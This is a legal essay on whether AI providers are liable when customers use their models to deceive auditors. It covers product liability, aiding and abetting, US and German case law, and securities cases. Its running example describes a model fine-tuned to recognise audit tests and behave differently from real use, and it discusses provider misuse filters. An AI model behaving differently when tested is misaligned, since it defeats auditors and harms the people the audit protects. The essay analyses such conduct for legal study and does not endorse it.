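This duty to warn would do little about audit deception. It protects customers from their own mistakes, but the lender in the running example deliberately ordered a system that fools its auditor. The people who need the warning are the auditor and the applicants, and a supplier's contract with the lender doesn't normally require the supplier to tell them anything.

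### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida applied the component rule to AI technology in May 2025, in a case about Character.AI, an app where people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, used the app heavily for months before he died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, the company that ran the app, along with its two founders and Google.

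Google had not made or distributed the app, but the founders of the company that made it had worked at Google on a language model called LaMDA. They left to start the company after Google declined to release LaMDA, citing safety and fairness policies. Google later supplied the company with cloud computing. In August 2024 it rehired the founders in a $2.7 billion deal that also gave it a licence to the company's model.

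In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss the claims against Google. She had to assume, as the court did in the Bosch order of 2017, that the claimant's factual allegations were true.

On the component claim, the judge first considered whether Google had supplied anything. If Character had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public, Google would not have supplied a component. She compared this with a case in which a generic drug maker copied a brand-name company's label, and the brand-name company had not supplied a component. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, which the judge found was enough on this point.

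Conway then found it plausible that Google had participated in the integration, because it had provided specialised chips and cloud infrastructure, and Garcia alleged that the product would not have existed without them. She contrasted Google with a seat maker that had only designed its car seats in collaboration with the carmaker. Finally, Garcia alleged that the model's human-like manner had made the app defective and caused her son's death.

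The finding on participation is the least convincing part of the ruling. Every AI product needs computing power, and under the official comment, technical services alone don't amount to participation. Google's renting out chips is poor evidence that it helped decide how the model would work in the app. If other courts followed Conway on this point, cloud companies could be liable for many products they had no part in designing.

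Garcia also accused Google of aiding and abetting, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help with it. The judge relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its own models to show knowledge, and on services that Google had tailored to Character's needs to show substantial help. The social media platforms in an earlier Supreme Court case against Twitter, by contrast, were open to everybody. The law professor Eric Goldman objected in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not consider at this stage what Google or Character had since done to fix the problem. Google might have believed the danger was over, in which case it did not know that Character was distributing a defective product.

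Conway also ruled that the app was a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks, and not for claims about the ideas or expressions in the chatbot's replies. This distinction would matter a good deal to anyone suing over a false letter.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. Its spokesperson denied that Google had created, designed or managed the app "or any component part of it" (Law360, *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026, before any jury had decided whether that was true, Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this and several similar cases (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court then dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked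 to teen suicide*).

In October 2026 Character.AI entered bankruptcy proceedings and began looking for a buyer, as Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Claimants can expect other small firms that build on large firms' technology to go bankrupt too. When the deployer has no money, the supplier is the obvious party to sue, whether or not it was much to blame.

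### The EU's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software counted as a product.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly includes AI systems among the products it covers, whether they run on the user's device or in the cloud. A component can be intangible, so a model built into another firm's system should qualify as one. The Directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Supply free of charge can still be commercial, so a company that gives away model weights to attract business can't safely rely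 on this exemption.

In the European Union, an injured person can claim against the manufacturer of the finished product. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the component made the product defective and the manufacturer had built it in or agreed to its inclusion. A component maker can't limit its liability to the victim by contract, or reduce it by showing that a third party contributed to the damage. A clause forbidding fraud in an AI provider's terms of service would therefore not protect the provider against an injured stranger. But the EU has no equivalent of the American rule on participation, so a component maker is liable only if the component itself is defective, however closely the maker worked on the rest of the product.

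Under the European version of the customer-specification defence, the component maker has a defence if it proves that the finished product's defect came from that product's design or from its manufacturer's instructions. On a literal reading, a supplier could plead the customer's instructions even if it knew exactly why the customer wanted a function. A court might well be reluctant to accept that.

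The Directive also covers products that somebody alters after their release. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then markets it or puts it to use, counts as the manufacturer of the modified version. Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions. It must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and it must create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. (The AI Act has a separate test for who becomes the provider after fine-tuning.)

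Manufacturers can usually defend themselves by showing that a defect probably arose after they released the product. They lose this defence if the defect comes from software or a substantial modification that they still control. Control includes authorising a modification and being able to supply updates. A provider that hosts a model and retrains it on request has both kinds of control.

Member states must pass their own laws to put the Directive into effect, and many are late. In *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), the law firm Reed Smith counted only three that had finished by late summer: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had draft legislation, seven had taken early steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no visible progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release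 on the vote. Austria's government still had no bill before parliament on 4 December, as Januschewsky noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026). An injured person generally can't sue a private company under a directive alone, so claimants in the late countries will have to rely on existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as they can.

### Is a deceptive model defective?

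Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use. American courts commonly ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk.

A provider would argue that a model that writes a convincing false letter on request is working as designed, and is no more defective than a word processor used to commit fraud. A claimant would answer that the fraud was foreseeable and that a model, unlike a word processor, can be trained to refuse such requests.

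The claimant's argument is fairly good when the request openly describes the deception. If a customer asks for invented results to show a safety inspector, the provider could have designed the model to refuse, with almost no effect on honest customers. The argument is much weaker when the customer asks only for a reassuring reply, since a model that refused would fail honest firms too. Another difficulty is that the complaint is really about what the letter said. The preamble to the European Union's Product Liability Directive excludes information from the definition of a product, and Judge Conway drew a similar line in *Garcia*.

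A customer who trains a model to recognise tests may well produce a defective system even if the original model had no defect. The original could learn to behave badly under test because it could learn to do almost anything, and if that were a defect, every model that can be fine-tuned would be defective.

### The harm that counts

A defective product gives rise to a claim under the EU Directive only if it causes a human being certain kinds of damage. These are death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data, with exceptions for things people use in their work. A claim can also cover the financial losses that result from any of these.

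The applicants the lender wrongly turned away have suffered discrimination and lost a chance to borrow. According to the preamble to the European Union's product liability directive, neither discrimination nor pure economic loss (financial loss that doesn't stem from injury or damage) triggers liability by itself. An investor in the lender has lost only money. The auditor is usually an organisation, so it can't claim at all. An applicant who became seriously ill after a rejection might try, but would have to prove that the defect caused the illness. Section 5 of the American Restatement also covers only harm to persons or property.

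The lender's provider would almost certainly owe nothing under product liability law in any of the four cases, even if its own engineers had built the deceptive feature. The applicants may have claims under discrimination or data protection law, which the Directive does not affect.

The rules have more effect when a deception conceals a physical danger. Suppose the customer, instead of lending money, makes an AI safety system for factory presses, and the auditor is a certification body. The system doesn't reliably stop the press when a hand is in the way. The customer hides this from the certifier, and a worker loses several fingers. Both legal systems recognise this harm, so the provider's liability depends on what the provider did.

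If the customer prompts a hosted model to write false test reports, the model is not part of the press, so neither set of component rules applies. The worker would have to argue that the model itself was a defective product, and the objections about content would probably defeat that claim.

When the customer fine-tunes the model on the provider's service, the model is a component that the service has altered to stop reliably only under test. In the United States, the worker could argue that the provider helped to fit the model to this product. But if the service automatically trained on whatever the customer uploaded, and nobody at the provider made a design decision, the provider's role looks more like work to a buyer's specification. In Europe, the provider would struggle to show that the defect arose outside its control, since the alteration took place on its own machines with its consent.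 Its best defence would be that the training examples were the customer's instructions.

If a customer downloads an open-weight model and alters it, the American claim against the provider is weak if the model was sound when downloaded, because the provider took no part in what the customer did next. In Europe, the customer would probably become the manufacturer of the altered model, and the provider could argue that the defect did not exist when it released the files. The worker might reply that a licence permitting changes authorises them. Under the preamble to the European Union's law, however, merely making it technically possible to add a component does not amount to consent. This gives the provider some support, since courts may reason about alterations in the same way.

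**Help from the provider's staff** is the clearest case for liability under section 5. Engineers who adapt the model to the press and help design the system around it have substantially participated, and the worker needn't prove that the engineers knew about the deception. If they only answered technical questions, the provider may still escape liability. In Europe, the provider could again cite the customer's instructions as a defence, but less convincingly if its own engineers had helped to write them.

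In all four versions, the deception makes little difference to the worker's claim, which would be much the same if the customer had been honest and the certifier had simply missed the fault. The Directive may help claimants most with evidence. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to make the provider disclose relevant records, which could include training data and messages with the customer. If the provider fails to hand them over, the court must presume that its product was defective unless the provider proves otherwise.

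## When does a supplier become an accomplice?

Accomplice liability fits audit deception better than product liability does, because it depends on knowingly helping someone else do wrong. The model needn't be defective, and the harm can be purely financial. An investor who loses money through a fraud may be able to recover it from someone who helped with the fraud. But the investor has to prove what the helper knew, while a worker injured by a faulty press usually doesn't have to prove what the manufacturer knew. Since 2023, the US Supreme Court has also decided three cases in favour of suppliers whose customers broke the law.

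### The burglar's bookkeeper

American lawyers call this kind of help *aiding and abetting*. The leading civil case is *Halberstam v. Welch*, which a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided in 1983. *Reading Minds* (Mentzer, 2025) recounts the facts. Linda Hamilton lived for five years with a serial burglar, who murdered one of his victims. She wasn't present and didn't know about the murder or his plan to burgle that house. But she had worked as his "banker, bookkeeper, recordkeeper, and secretary" while the couple went from poor to rich, even though he had no outside job. The court held her liable for the death.

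It set out three elements:

1. The person whom the defendant helps commits a wrongful act that causes an injury.
2. When giving the help, the defendant is generally aware of playing a role in some illegal or wrongful activity.
3. The defendant knowingly and substantially assists the wrong.

The court considered six factors to decide whether help is substantial: the nature of the wrongful act, the amount of help, whether the defendant was present, their relationship with the wrongdoer, their state of mind, and how long the help lasted. Hamilton was absent, but she had helped for years and knew where the goods came from. It was enough that she knew her partner was committing some kind of property crime at night, even if she didn't foresee the murder, because violence is a foreseeable risk of that kind of crime.

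Some of these factors would favor an AI provider, which is absent when the deception happens and has a distant, commercial relationship with most customers. The amount of help is less favorable, because a language model may compose a lender's entire lie, whereas a word processor only formats it. Hamilton's work was also ordinary clerical work, much of which a model could now do, but it was wrongful because of what she knew about the man she was doing it for.

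Criminal liability has stricter requirements. Under a federal statute, a person who aids a federal crime can receive the same punishment as the person who commits it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2474. Elements Of Aiding And Abetting*, an archived page of a manual for prosecutors, lists what the government must prove: that someone committed the crime, and that the accused assisted or took part, specifically intended to help, and had whatever intent the crime itself requires. The Ninth Circuit's *4.1 Aiding and Abetting (18 U.S.C. § 2(a))*, a model jury instruction, adds that the accused must have known about the crime in advance, while there was still a realistic chance to withdraw.

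To charge OpenAI over the fake client notes in Minnesota, a prosecutor would need to find someone at the company who knew about the fraud before ChatGPT wrote the notes and who meant to help. Nothing in the public announcements suggests that such a person existed.

### Three suppliers at the Supreme Court

In 2016 Congress allowed victims of terrorism to sue anyone who aids an attack by "knowingly providing substantial assistance", and named *Halberstam* as the proper framework for these cases. Courts then had to apply a test from a case about a burglar's household to banks, drug companies and social media platforms. Some made the third element very easy to satisfy. Mentzer cites appeals courts that treated help as "knowing" unless the defendant gave it by accident.

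In 2017, a gunman trained by the terrorist group ISIS killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Twitter, Google and Facebook in the case that became *Twitter v. Taamneh*. They alleged that ISIS used the platforms to recruit, raise money and spread propaganda, and that the companies had known this for years and failed to remove the material. The appeals court let the claim proceed, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected it in 2023.

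The justices reasoned that aiding and abetting means consciously and culpably taking part in a wrong. The companies had the same distant relationship with ISIS as with their billion-plus other users, and hadn't encouraged or advised the group or given it special treatment. They had provided a service to everyone and then, at most, stood back and watched. The relatives also relied on the companies' recommendation algorithms, which had shown ISIS material to interested users. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Finds Tech Companies Not Liable for Terrorism*, the Court called this "passive assistance" and said a mere failure to act would be culpable only with a strong showing of both help and guilty knowledge.

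In the next case, Mexico sued seven American gun manufacturers, alleging that they supplied dealers who they knew were selling illegally to traffickers for the drug cartels. A federal statute protects gun makers from most claims over other people's crimes, but not if the maker itself knowingly broke a law on gun sales, which can include aiding a dealer's offence. In *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc., et al. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous U.S. Supreme Court that Mexico hadn't plausibly alleged that the manufacturers aided the dealers' illegal sales.

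Kagan applied federal criminal law. An accomplice must do something to further the crime and must intend to make it easier. She quoted Judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1938 that an accomplice takes part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about". She then drew three further principles from earlier cases:

- Liability is usually for helping with specific wrongful acts. A claimant who alleges help with a whole category of wrongdoing must show help that is "pervasive, systemic, and culpable".
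- Failing to act is rarely enough unless the defendant had a separate duty to act.
- Routine business that occasionally happens to help a criminal is unlikely to count.

Mexico's complaint had problems with all of these. It didn't identify particular illegal sales or name the rogue dealers. The manufacturers sold to wholesalers, who sold to the dealers, and Mexico gave no reason to think that the manufacturers kept track of individual dealers. Kagan had little doubt that the manufacturers knew illegal sales were happening. She also accepted that they could plausibly have done more to find out who was responsible, but she regarded their failure to do so as indifference rather than assistance.

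Mexico had also complained about the guns' design, including serial numbers that criminals could remove. Kagan answered that the manufacturers couldn't become accomplices by failing to make improvements that federal law didn't require. An AI provider accused of failing to train its model to refuse dishonest requests could give the same answer. That failure might support a claim that the model was defective, but it is weak evidence that the provider intended to help anyone lie.

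Kagan described *Direct Sales*, a 1943 case, to show what *would* be enough. A mail-order pharmacy sold morphine to a small-town doctor, John Tate, who was distributing it illegally. The average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. Tate was buying 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month, at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him special discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, although the federal narcotics bureau had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. The Supreme Court upheld the pharmacy's conviction.

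The third recent case went furthest, but it concerned only copyright. Cox Communications supplies internet access to about six million subscribers. Sony and other music companies hired a firm to detect illegal file sharing with software, and over roughly two years the firm sent Cox 163,148 notices of such sharing on particular connections. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, but it ended service for 32 of them over copyright infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

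In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that Cox, an internet provider, wasn't liable for its customers' copyright infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote for seven of them that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use the service that way. A copyright owner can prove this intent in two ways, by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service was "tailored to" infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Neither was true of Cox, which discouraged file sharing and sold ordinary internet access. Cox kept serving customers it knew were infringing, but that wasn't enough to prove intent.

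Lower courts had long held suppliers liable if they knew about copyright infringement and materially contributed to it. Law professor Ochoa (2026) writes in a guest post, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, that the Supreme Court majority seems to have rejected a standard more than 50 years old. The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers*, expects the decision to make it generally harder to hold online platforms, including AI companies, liable for their users' infringements.

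None of the three decisions settles how a state court should treat a claim that a provider aided a fraud, because each concerned a federal statute and civil claims for aiding fraud mostly come under state law. *Taamneh* is likely to have the widest influence because the Supreme Court drew its reasoning from the general common law. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet* suggests that the ruling could clarify what aiding and abetting means wherever a statute leaves the term undefined. A writer at Lawfare argued that the Court had effectively rewritten the terrorism statute by replacing the framework Congress chose. Either way, lawyers defending an AI provider against such a claim would cite *Taamneh* early.

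### Knowing about some customers, and knowing about this one

A provider might object that accomplice liability can't sensibly apply to a general-purpose supplier. With millions of customers, it always knows that some are dishonest, and it helps all of them. If knowledge and help were enough for liability, it would be an accomplice to every fraud committed with its model.

The courts deal with this by distinguishing general knowledge that some customers are dishonest from specific knowledge that this lender is deceiving this auditor. In *Smith & Wesson*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a company doesn't become an accomplice merely by knowing that "some bad actors" are taking advantage of its products, even if it could do more to stop them. (The "general awareness" in *Halberstam* is a different idea. Hamilton didn't know the details of the burglaries, but she knew whose crimes they were.)

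This answers the objection, but leaves open whether specific knowledge is enough by itself. Mentzer relates some examples the justices raised during the argument in *Taamneh*. Kagan asked about a bank that knew Osama bin Laden had opened an account and was using it for terrorism. Edwin Kneedler, representing the US government, agreed that the bank could be liable. Justice Samuel Alito then asked about a telephone company that had learned a gangster was using his phone for mob business. Kneedler replied, "Perhaps not. Probably not", and added that it depended, even though the telephone company, like the bank, would have known exactly who its customer was and what he was doing.

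Two years later, Kagan wrote that even if the manufacturers had known which dealers were breaking the law, it was "far from clear that such behavior, without more, could ever count". The pharmacy in *Direct Sales* had encouraged a known criminal to buy, which goes beyond selling to him on the same terms as everyone else.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor was more willing to infer intent from knowledge. In a separate opinion joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, she agreed with the result in *Cox* but wrote that the majority should have asked whether Cox was liable under the common law of aiding and abetting. Under that law, people can count as intending a result if they act knowing that it is substantially certain to follow. In her example, someone who hands over a gun knowing for certain that the recipient will shoot a person with it may be liable even without wanting anyone shot. Mentzer proposes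 a similar sliding scale for terrorism cases, where weaker proof of the defendant's state of mind requires stronger proof of substantial help, and vice versa.

Under Sotomayor's approach, a provider that knew the lender was lying and still let its model write the lender's answers would be at serious risk of being held liable. Under Kagan's, it could argue that it had treated the lender like any other customer. A claimant's best reply is probably that a telephone company only carries what the gangster says, whereas the model produces a new false document at each request. The provider would answer that the model automatically produces documents for everybody, much as Twitter's algorithm recommended posts. No decision squarely supports either side, but the claimant's distinction seems real, because the false document in this example is itself the deception.

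The emphasis on specific knowledge also gives suppliers a reason not to look into what their customers do. Mexico accused the gun makers of taking this see-no-evil approach, but this did not change the outcome. Sotomayor objected that the majority in *Cox* had left internet companies free to sell a connection to any infringer, even one who told them that a more scrupulous company had just cut him off for piracy. Treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge helps only a little, because a company must already suspect something specific before it can avoid confirming it. A provider that never examines what its customers do may never form such a suspicion.

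### Two German rulings

German courts have dealt more directly with the supplier of a deceptive component. In July 2021 the Bundesgerichtshof (BGH), Germany's highest civil court, decided a small claim by two Volkswagen shareholders against the company that supplied the engine software. The published judgment doesn't name the company, but the description fits Bosch.

In the BGH's *Schadensersatzanspruch eines Aktionärs im Zusammenhang mit dem Dieselskandal* (2021), shareholders sued the supplier of software used in Volkswagen's diesels. They had bought Volkswagen preference shares for €12,234.60 in December 2013 and sold them for €8,474.40 on 21 September 2015. Volkswagen had admitted to US authorities on 3 September that the cars contained a defeat device, but it did not inform the stock market until 22 September. The shareholders claimed the difference in price from the supplier, arguing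 that by delivering the software it had aided Volkswagen's failure to inform investors in time.

Under German law, anything that objectively promotes a wrong or makes it easier can count as help, even if the wrong would have happened anyway or the help came before the wrongdoer decided to act. The supplier still won its case, and the court didn't need to consider what the supplier had known.

The judges reasoned that the software had helped to create Volkswagen's *duty* to tell investors something. Creating a duty doesn't ordinarily help anyone to breach it. If it did, anyone who gave a company something to hide would automatically have helped it with the hiding. The court compared the case with bribery: a person who bribes an employee doesn't thereby help the employee evade tax on the bribe. To aid someone's silence, a supplier has to encourage or strengthen the decision to stay silent,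 by advice or by action, and the shareholders hadn't alleged that. The court left room for an exception if the supplier had its own legal duty to protect investors, but found that it had none. (The US Supreme Court makes a similar exception for a defendant with an independent duty to act.)

The judgment covered only investors. The court assumed for the sake of argument that supplying the software had wronged the people who bought the cars, but held that this didn't automatically wrong shareholders.

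Two years later, in *Haftung des Motorherstellers wegen Schutzgesetzverletzung in einem sog. Dieselfall* (2023), a different panel of the BGH considered a claim by the buyer of a used Porsche Macan against the separate company that had developed and built the car's diesel engine. The maker of every new car in the EU issues a certificate stating that the car complies with the law. The court held that only the car's maker has a duty to make the certificate correct, so the engine maker can't be liable as if it had issued a false one itself.

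But the engine maker can be liable as an accomplice if the buyer proves that the car maker intentionally issued the false certificate, and that the engine maker knew of this wrong, intended it, and meant to help. Deliberately helping someone who is merely careless doesn't count. German law normally presumes that a car maker was at fault for a false certificate, but a buyer who sues the engine maker has to prove the car maker's fault.

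This buyer's claim failed. One complaint concerned software that reduced pollution controls outside a certain temperature range, but the lower court hadn't found that the car maker intentionally issued a false certificate about it. The other concerned a defeat device that the authorities had already ordered the companies to remove, but the buyer hadn't shown that it was still in the car when he bought it. The case therefore shows that an engine maker can in principle be an accomplice, but it doesn't provide an example of a successful claim.

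The rulings are slightly hard to reconcile. An engine with illegal software arguably also just gives the car maker something to hide, in which case supplying it shouldn't count as helping with a false certificate either. The 2023 panel didn't discuss this. The most likely explanation is that the certificate concerns the car that contains the engine and protects the person who buys it, while an investor has a less direct connection to the car.

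### The thing hidden and the means of hiding it

The 2021 ruling suggests a distinction between supplying what a customer later hides and supplying the means of hiding it. If a lender uses an AI model that treats some loan applicants unfairly, then lies about this to its auditor, the provider may have helped with the discrimination, but on the court's reasoning it didn't help with the lie. If the lender also uses the model to write the lie, the provider has supplied the means of hiding the discrimination.

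The same product can be the means of one deception and the thing concealed in another. Volkswagen used software to deceive regulators by changing the results of their emissions tests, but it only concealed that software from investors. So a claimant has to say whom the customer deceived and how the model contributed to that deception. A provider that helped the lender deceive its discrimination auditor hasn't necessarily helped it mislead its shareholders later. American courts might extend liability further, because the court in *Halberstam* held Hamilton liable for the foreseeable results of the crimes she helped with. An applicant whom the lender rejected after a dishonest audit could argue that continued discrimination was a foreseeable result of the deception.

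When the lender asks a hosted model to write false answers, the provider has clearly supplied the means. German law would probably count this as help, and the writing could be substantial help under *Halberstam*. But the provider is ordinarily not an accomplice, because nobody there knows that the answers are false, or even that the lender is facing an audit.

If a lender uses the provider's fine-tuning service to train a model to assess loans unfairly, and separately lies about it, the service has helped create what the lender is hiding. In the running example, though, the lender trains the model to treat test applicants differently from real ones, so the altered model is itself the means of deceiving the auditor. Drawing on the idea of tailoring in *Cox*, a claimant might argue that this feature has no lawful use. The provider would reply that its service is fine-tuning in general, which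 has many lawful uses. That reply looks stronger, because the U.S. Supreme Court considered what Cox offered to all its subscribers, and here the lender did the tailoring. But the provider also continues to run the altered model, sometimes for months. If its staff discover the purpose during that time, they still have a realistic chance to withdraw, and the provider is knowingly helping the lender if it continues the service.

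A provider that releases open weights is in the safest position. It supplied the model that the lender used to deceive its auditors, but like the gun makers, it doesn't know which customers are doing this, and it has no wholesaler to ask. A claimant would need evidence that the provider had promoted the model for fooling auditors, or that the model was so specialised that it had little other use.

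The provider is most exposed to liability when its own engineers help the lender. They give the lender individual attention, which was missing in *Taamneh* and counted against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. They may also learn what the feature is for, and IAV's guilty plea shows that continuing the work after that can make the provider criminally liable. If the lender's innocent explanation convinces the engineers, the provider isn't an accomplice, however much work they did. In cases between these two, evidence like that in *Direct Sales* would matter a great deal. If a regulator warned the provider that the lender was faking its audits, and the sales team responded by offering a discount on a larger contract, a jury could easily conclude that the provider wanted the lender's business whatever the model was being used for.

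### When only the software has noticed

Large providers can't read everything their customers send, so some use automated filters to look for misuse. If a filter flags the lender's account as possible fraud and no employee opens the alert, does the provider know about it?

No court seems to have decided this about a company's own monitoring. The closest discussion is Sotomayor's opinion in *Cox*, which concerned notices from somebody else's software. She objected to what the notices left out, not to the fact that software had produced them. A notice identified a connection, which might belong to a household, a university or a smaller internet company with thousands of customers of its own. Cox could be nearly certain that someone would use a connection to infringe again and still not know who. Sotomayor thought this lack of knowledge defeated the claim that Cox intended to help.

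A flag from an AI provider's filter differs in two ways. It often identifies the user more precisely, because it points to a particular customer's account and the text that the customer sent. (If the lender reaches the model through another company's application, the flag may identify only that company, leaving the provider in the same position as Cox.) But it is weaker evidence that anything wrong has happened. Software can match a shared file to a known song fairly reliably, but it can't determine whether a reassuring letter to an auditor is true without information about the lender's business.

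The error rate therefore matters. If a filter flags 1,000 accounts and 50 of them are deceiving auditors, the provider knows that the group includes about 50 frauds but can't say that any particular customer is committing one. This is still general knowledge, though about a much smaller group. If 950 of the 1,000 are deceiving auditors, it is hard to deny that the provider knows about nearly every one of them. A flag might be that reliable when a customer openly asks the model to invent test results for an inspector.

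An unread flag may support a claim for negligence, but it normally won't make the provider an accomplice. Accomplice liability, at least as *Taamneh* describes it, is for people who consciously take part in a wrong, and nobody at the company is conscious of an alert that no one has opened. There is still a respectable argument for treating even an unread flag as knowledge, because the company designed the filter, chose what it looks for, and may let it suspend accounts without human approval. If a flag is reliable enough to cut off a paying customer, the company can't easily claim that it means nothing. But counting every flag as knowledge would penalise providers for installing filters.

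A provider probably has actual knowledge once an employee reads a flagged prompt, understands it and leaves the account open. A manager who tells the review team to skip alerts about the largest customers looks deliberately ignorant, at least if the manager already suspects what a particular alert would show. The music companies had somewhat similar evidence against Cox, whose employees had written that they were frustrated with the infringement notices and unwilling to lose subscribers' payments. That evidence wasn't enough to uphold the verdict against Cox under copyright law. In a fraud case, a court that infers intent from knowledge might give such messages much more weight.

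Whether a provider is an accomplice also depends on when its staff learn of the deception. If they open the alert a week after the model wrote the lender's first false letter, they have learned too late to be accomplices to that letter, but they can still stop the next one.

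## What happened to suppliers who helped customers mislead financial auditors?

In the early 2000s, several American suppliers helped their customers mislead financial auditors. They used false documents, as the lender does when it prompts a hosted model. Investors who sued two of these suppliers recovered nothing from them, but the US financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), collected $45 million from the same two companies over a similar scheme.

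### Charter's set-top boxes

In late 2000 Charter Communications, a cable television company, was about to miss its cash-flow target by $15 to $20 million. According to investors who later sued, it closed the gap with help from Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola, which made the digital boxes that its subscribers connected to their televisions. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Stoneridge Investment Partners, LLC v. Scientific-Atlanta, Inc* (2008), the justices had to take the investors' account as true. The scheme had three steps:

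1. Charter agreed to pay the suppliers $20 extra for each box until the end of the year.
2. The suppliers gave the money back by buying advertising from Charter at inflated prices.
3. Charter counted the advertising payments as revenue at once, but treated the extra $20 as part of the cost of equipment, which a company spreads over several years.

Charter's accounts looked better even though the company was no richer. The law firm Simpson Thacher puts the alleged effect on operating cash flow at $17 million in one quarter. Charter later restated its accounts, according to Troutman's *D&O Liability*.

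The scheme would fail if Charter's auditor, Arthur Andersen, realised that the two halves were connected, so the companies produced paperwork to keep them apart. Scientific-Atlanta blamed the price rise on higher manufacturing costs in a document that the investors' lawyer called false at oral argument (U.S. Supreme Court, 2007). Motorola signed a contract that made Charter pay $20 for every box it ordered but didn't take, and both companies expected Charter to take fewer than it ordered. They also backdated the new price agreements to make them look a month older than the advertising deals.

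The suppliers had no part in preparing Charter's accounts. In their own books, the two sets of payments cancelled out.

### Why the investors couldn't sue the suppliers

The investors relied on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the main federal ban on securities fraud. But the U.S. Supreme Court had already held in *Central Bank v. First Interstate Bank* (1994) that private investors can't sue anyone for aiding and abetting under section 10(b). In that case, buyers of bonds had accused the bonds' trustee, a bank, of aiding the sellers' fraud. The bank had agreed to put off an independent review of a doubtful land valuation.

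In 1995, Congress gave the SEC, but not investors, the power to pursue people who knowingly give substantial assistance to a securities fraud. In 2010, it extended that power to cover people who help recklessly.

The Charter investors therefore had to argue that the suppliers had committed fraud themselves. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who had also written the *Central Bank* opinion, accepted part of this argument. *Stoneridge*, a post on the blog SEC Actions, quotes his view that "conduct itself can be deceptive". He added that the suppliers had also made statements, including the backdated contracts.

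The claim failed because investors must show that they relied on the defendant's own deception. Schapiro, Bishop and Pincus (2008), whose firm represented the suppliers, explain this reasoning in *Stoneridge Investment Partners v. Scientific-Atlanta, Inc., No. 06-43*. People who bought Charter's shares had relied on its published accounts and had never seen the contracts behind them. The investors argued that a share price reflects a company's real transactions as well as its statements. Kennedy thought that accepting this argument would expose everyone who does business with a listed company to lawsuits from its shareholders.

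He also reasoned that Charter, not the suppliers, had misled the auditor. Herrick, Feinstein's *U.S. Supreme Court's Decision in Stoneridge Investment Partners, LLC v. Scientific-Atlanta, Inc* (2008) quotes him as writing that nothing the suppliers did made it "necessary or inevitable" for Charter to record the deals as it did. The vote was 5–3, according to Foley's *Supreme Court Further Restricts Private Securities Claims Alleging Deceptive Conduct* (2008). Justice John Paul Stevens dissented. According to the Federalist Society's summary, his main point was that the bank in *Central Bank* had only helped, while Scientific-Atlanta had committed plainly deceptive acts of its own.

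Arthur Andersen relied on the suppliers' papers, but it had no claim under section 10(b) because it hadn't bought any shares. The investors had bought shares, but they had no claim against the suppliers under that section either, because they hadn't relied on the papers.

An investor in the lender would have an even weaker federal claim against a model provider. The provider of a hosted model hasn't signed or backdated anything, so even Stevens might have treated it like the bank. Kennedy's second argument fits one kind of AI deception badly, though. Charter still had to decide how to record the deals, but once a lender has installed a credit model that recognises test applications, the auditor's own test produces the false result without any further decision. The claim would still fail for lack of reliance if the investor had never heard of the model.

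### The same suppliers and Adelphia

Scientific-Atlanta and Motorola had made similar deals with Adelphia, another cable company, which collapsed in 2002. In August 2000 Adelphia asked both suppliers to raise their prices and return the increase as "marketing support". Adelphia recorded the higher prices as equipment costs and subtracted the returned money from its reported marketing expenses, which raised its reported earnings.

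On 22 June 2006 the SEC (2006) charged Scientific-Atlanta with aiding and abetting Adelphia's reporting violations. It alleged that the company knew several facts that together gave the scheme away:

- The price increase applied to boxes that Adelphia had already received.
- Adelphia had asked for a commercially unreasonable amount of marketing money.
- It kept asking for more after the main marketing push should have ended.
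- It wanted the agreement for an accounting benefit.
- One of the contracts gave a false reason for the price increase.

Scientific-Atlanta paid $20 million without admitting or denying the allegations. Adelphia had used the deal to inflate its earnings by about $43 million.

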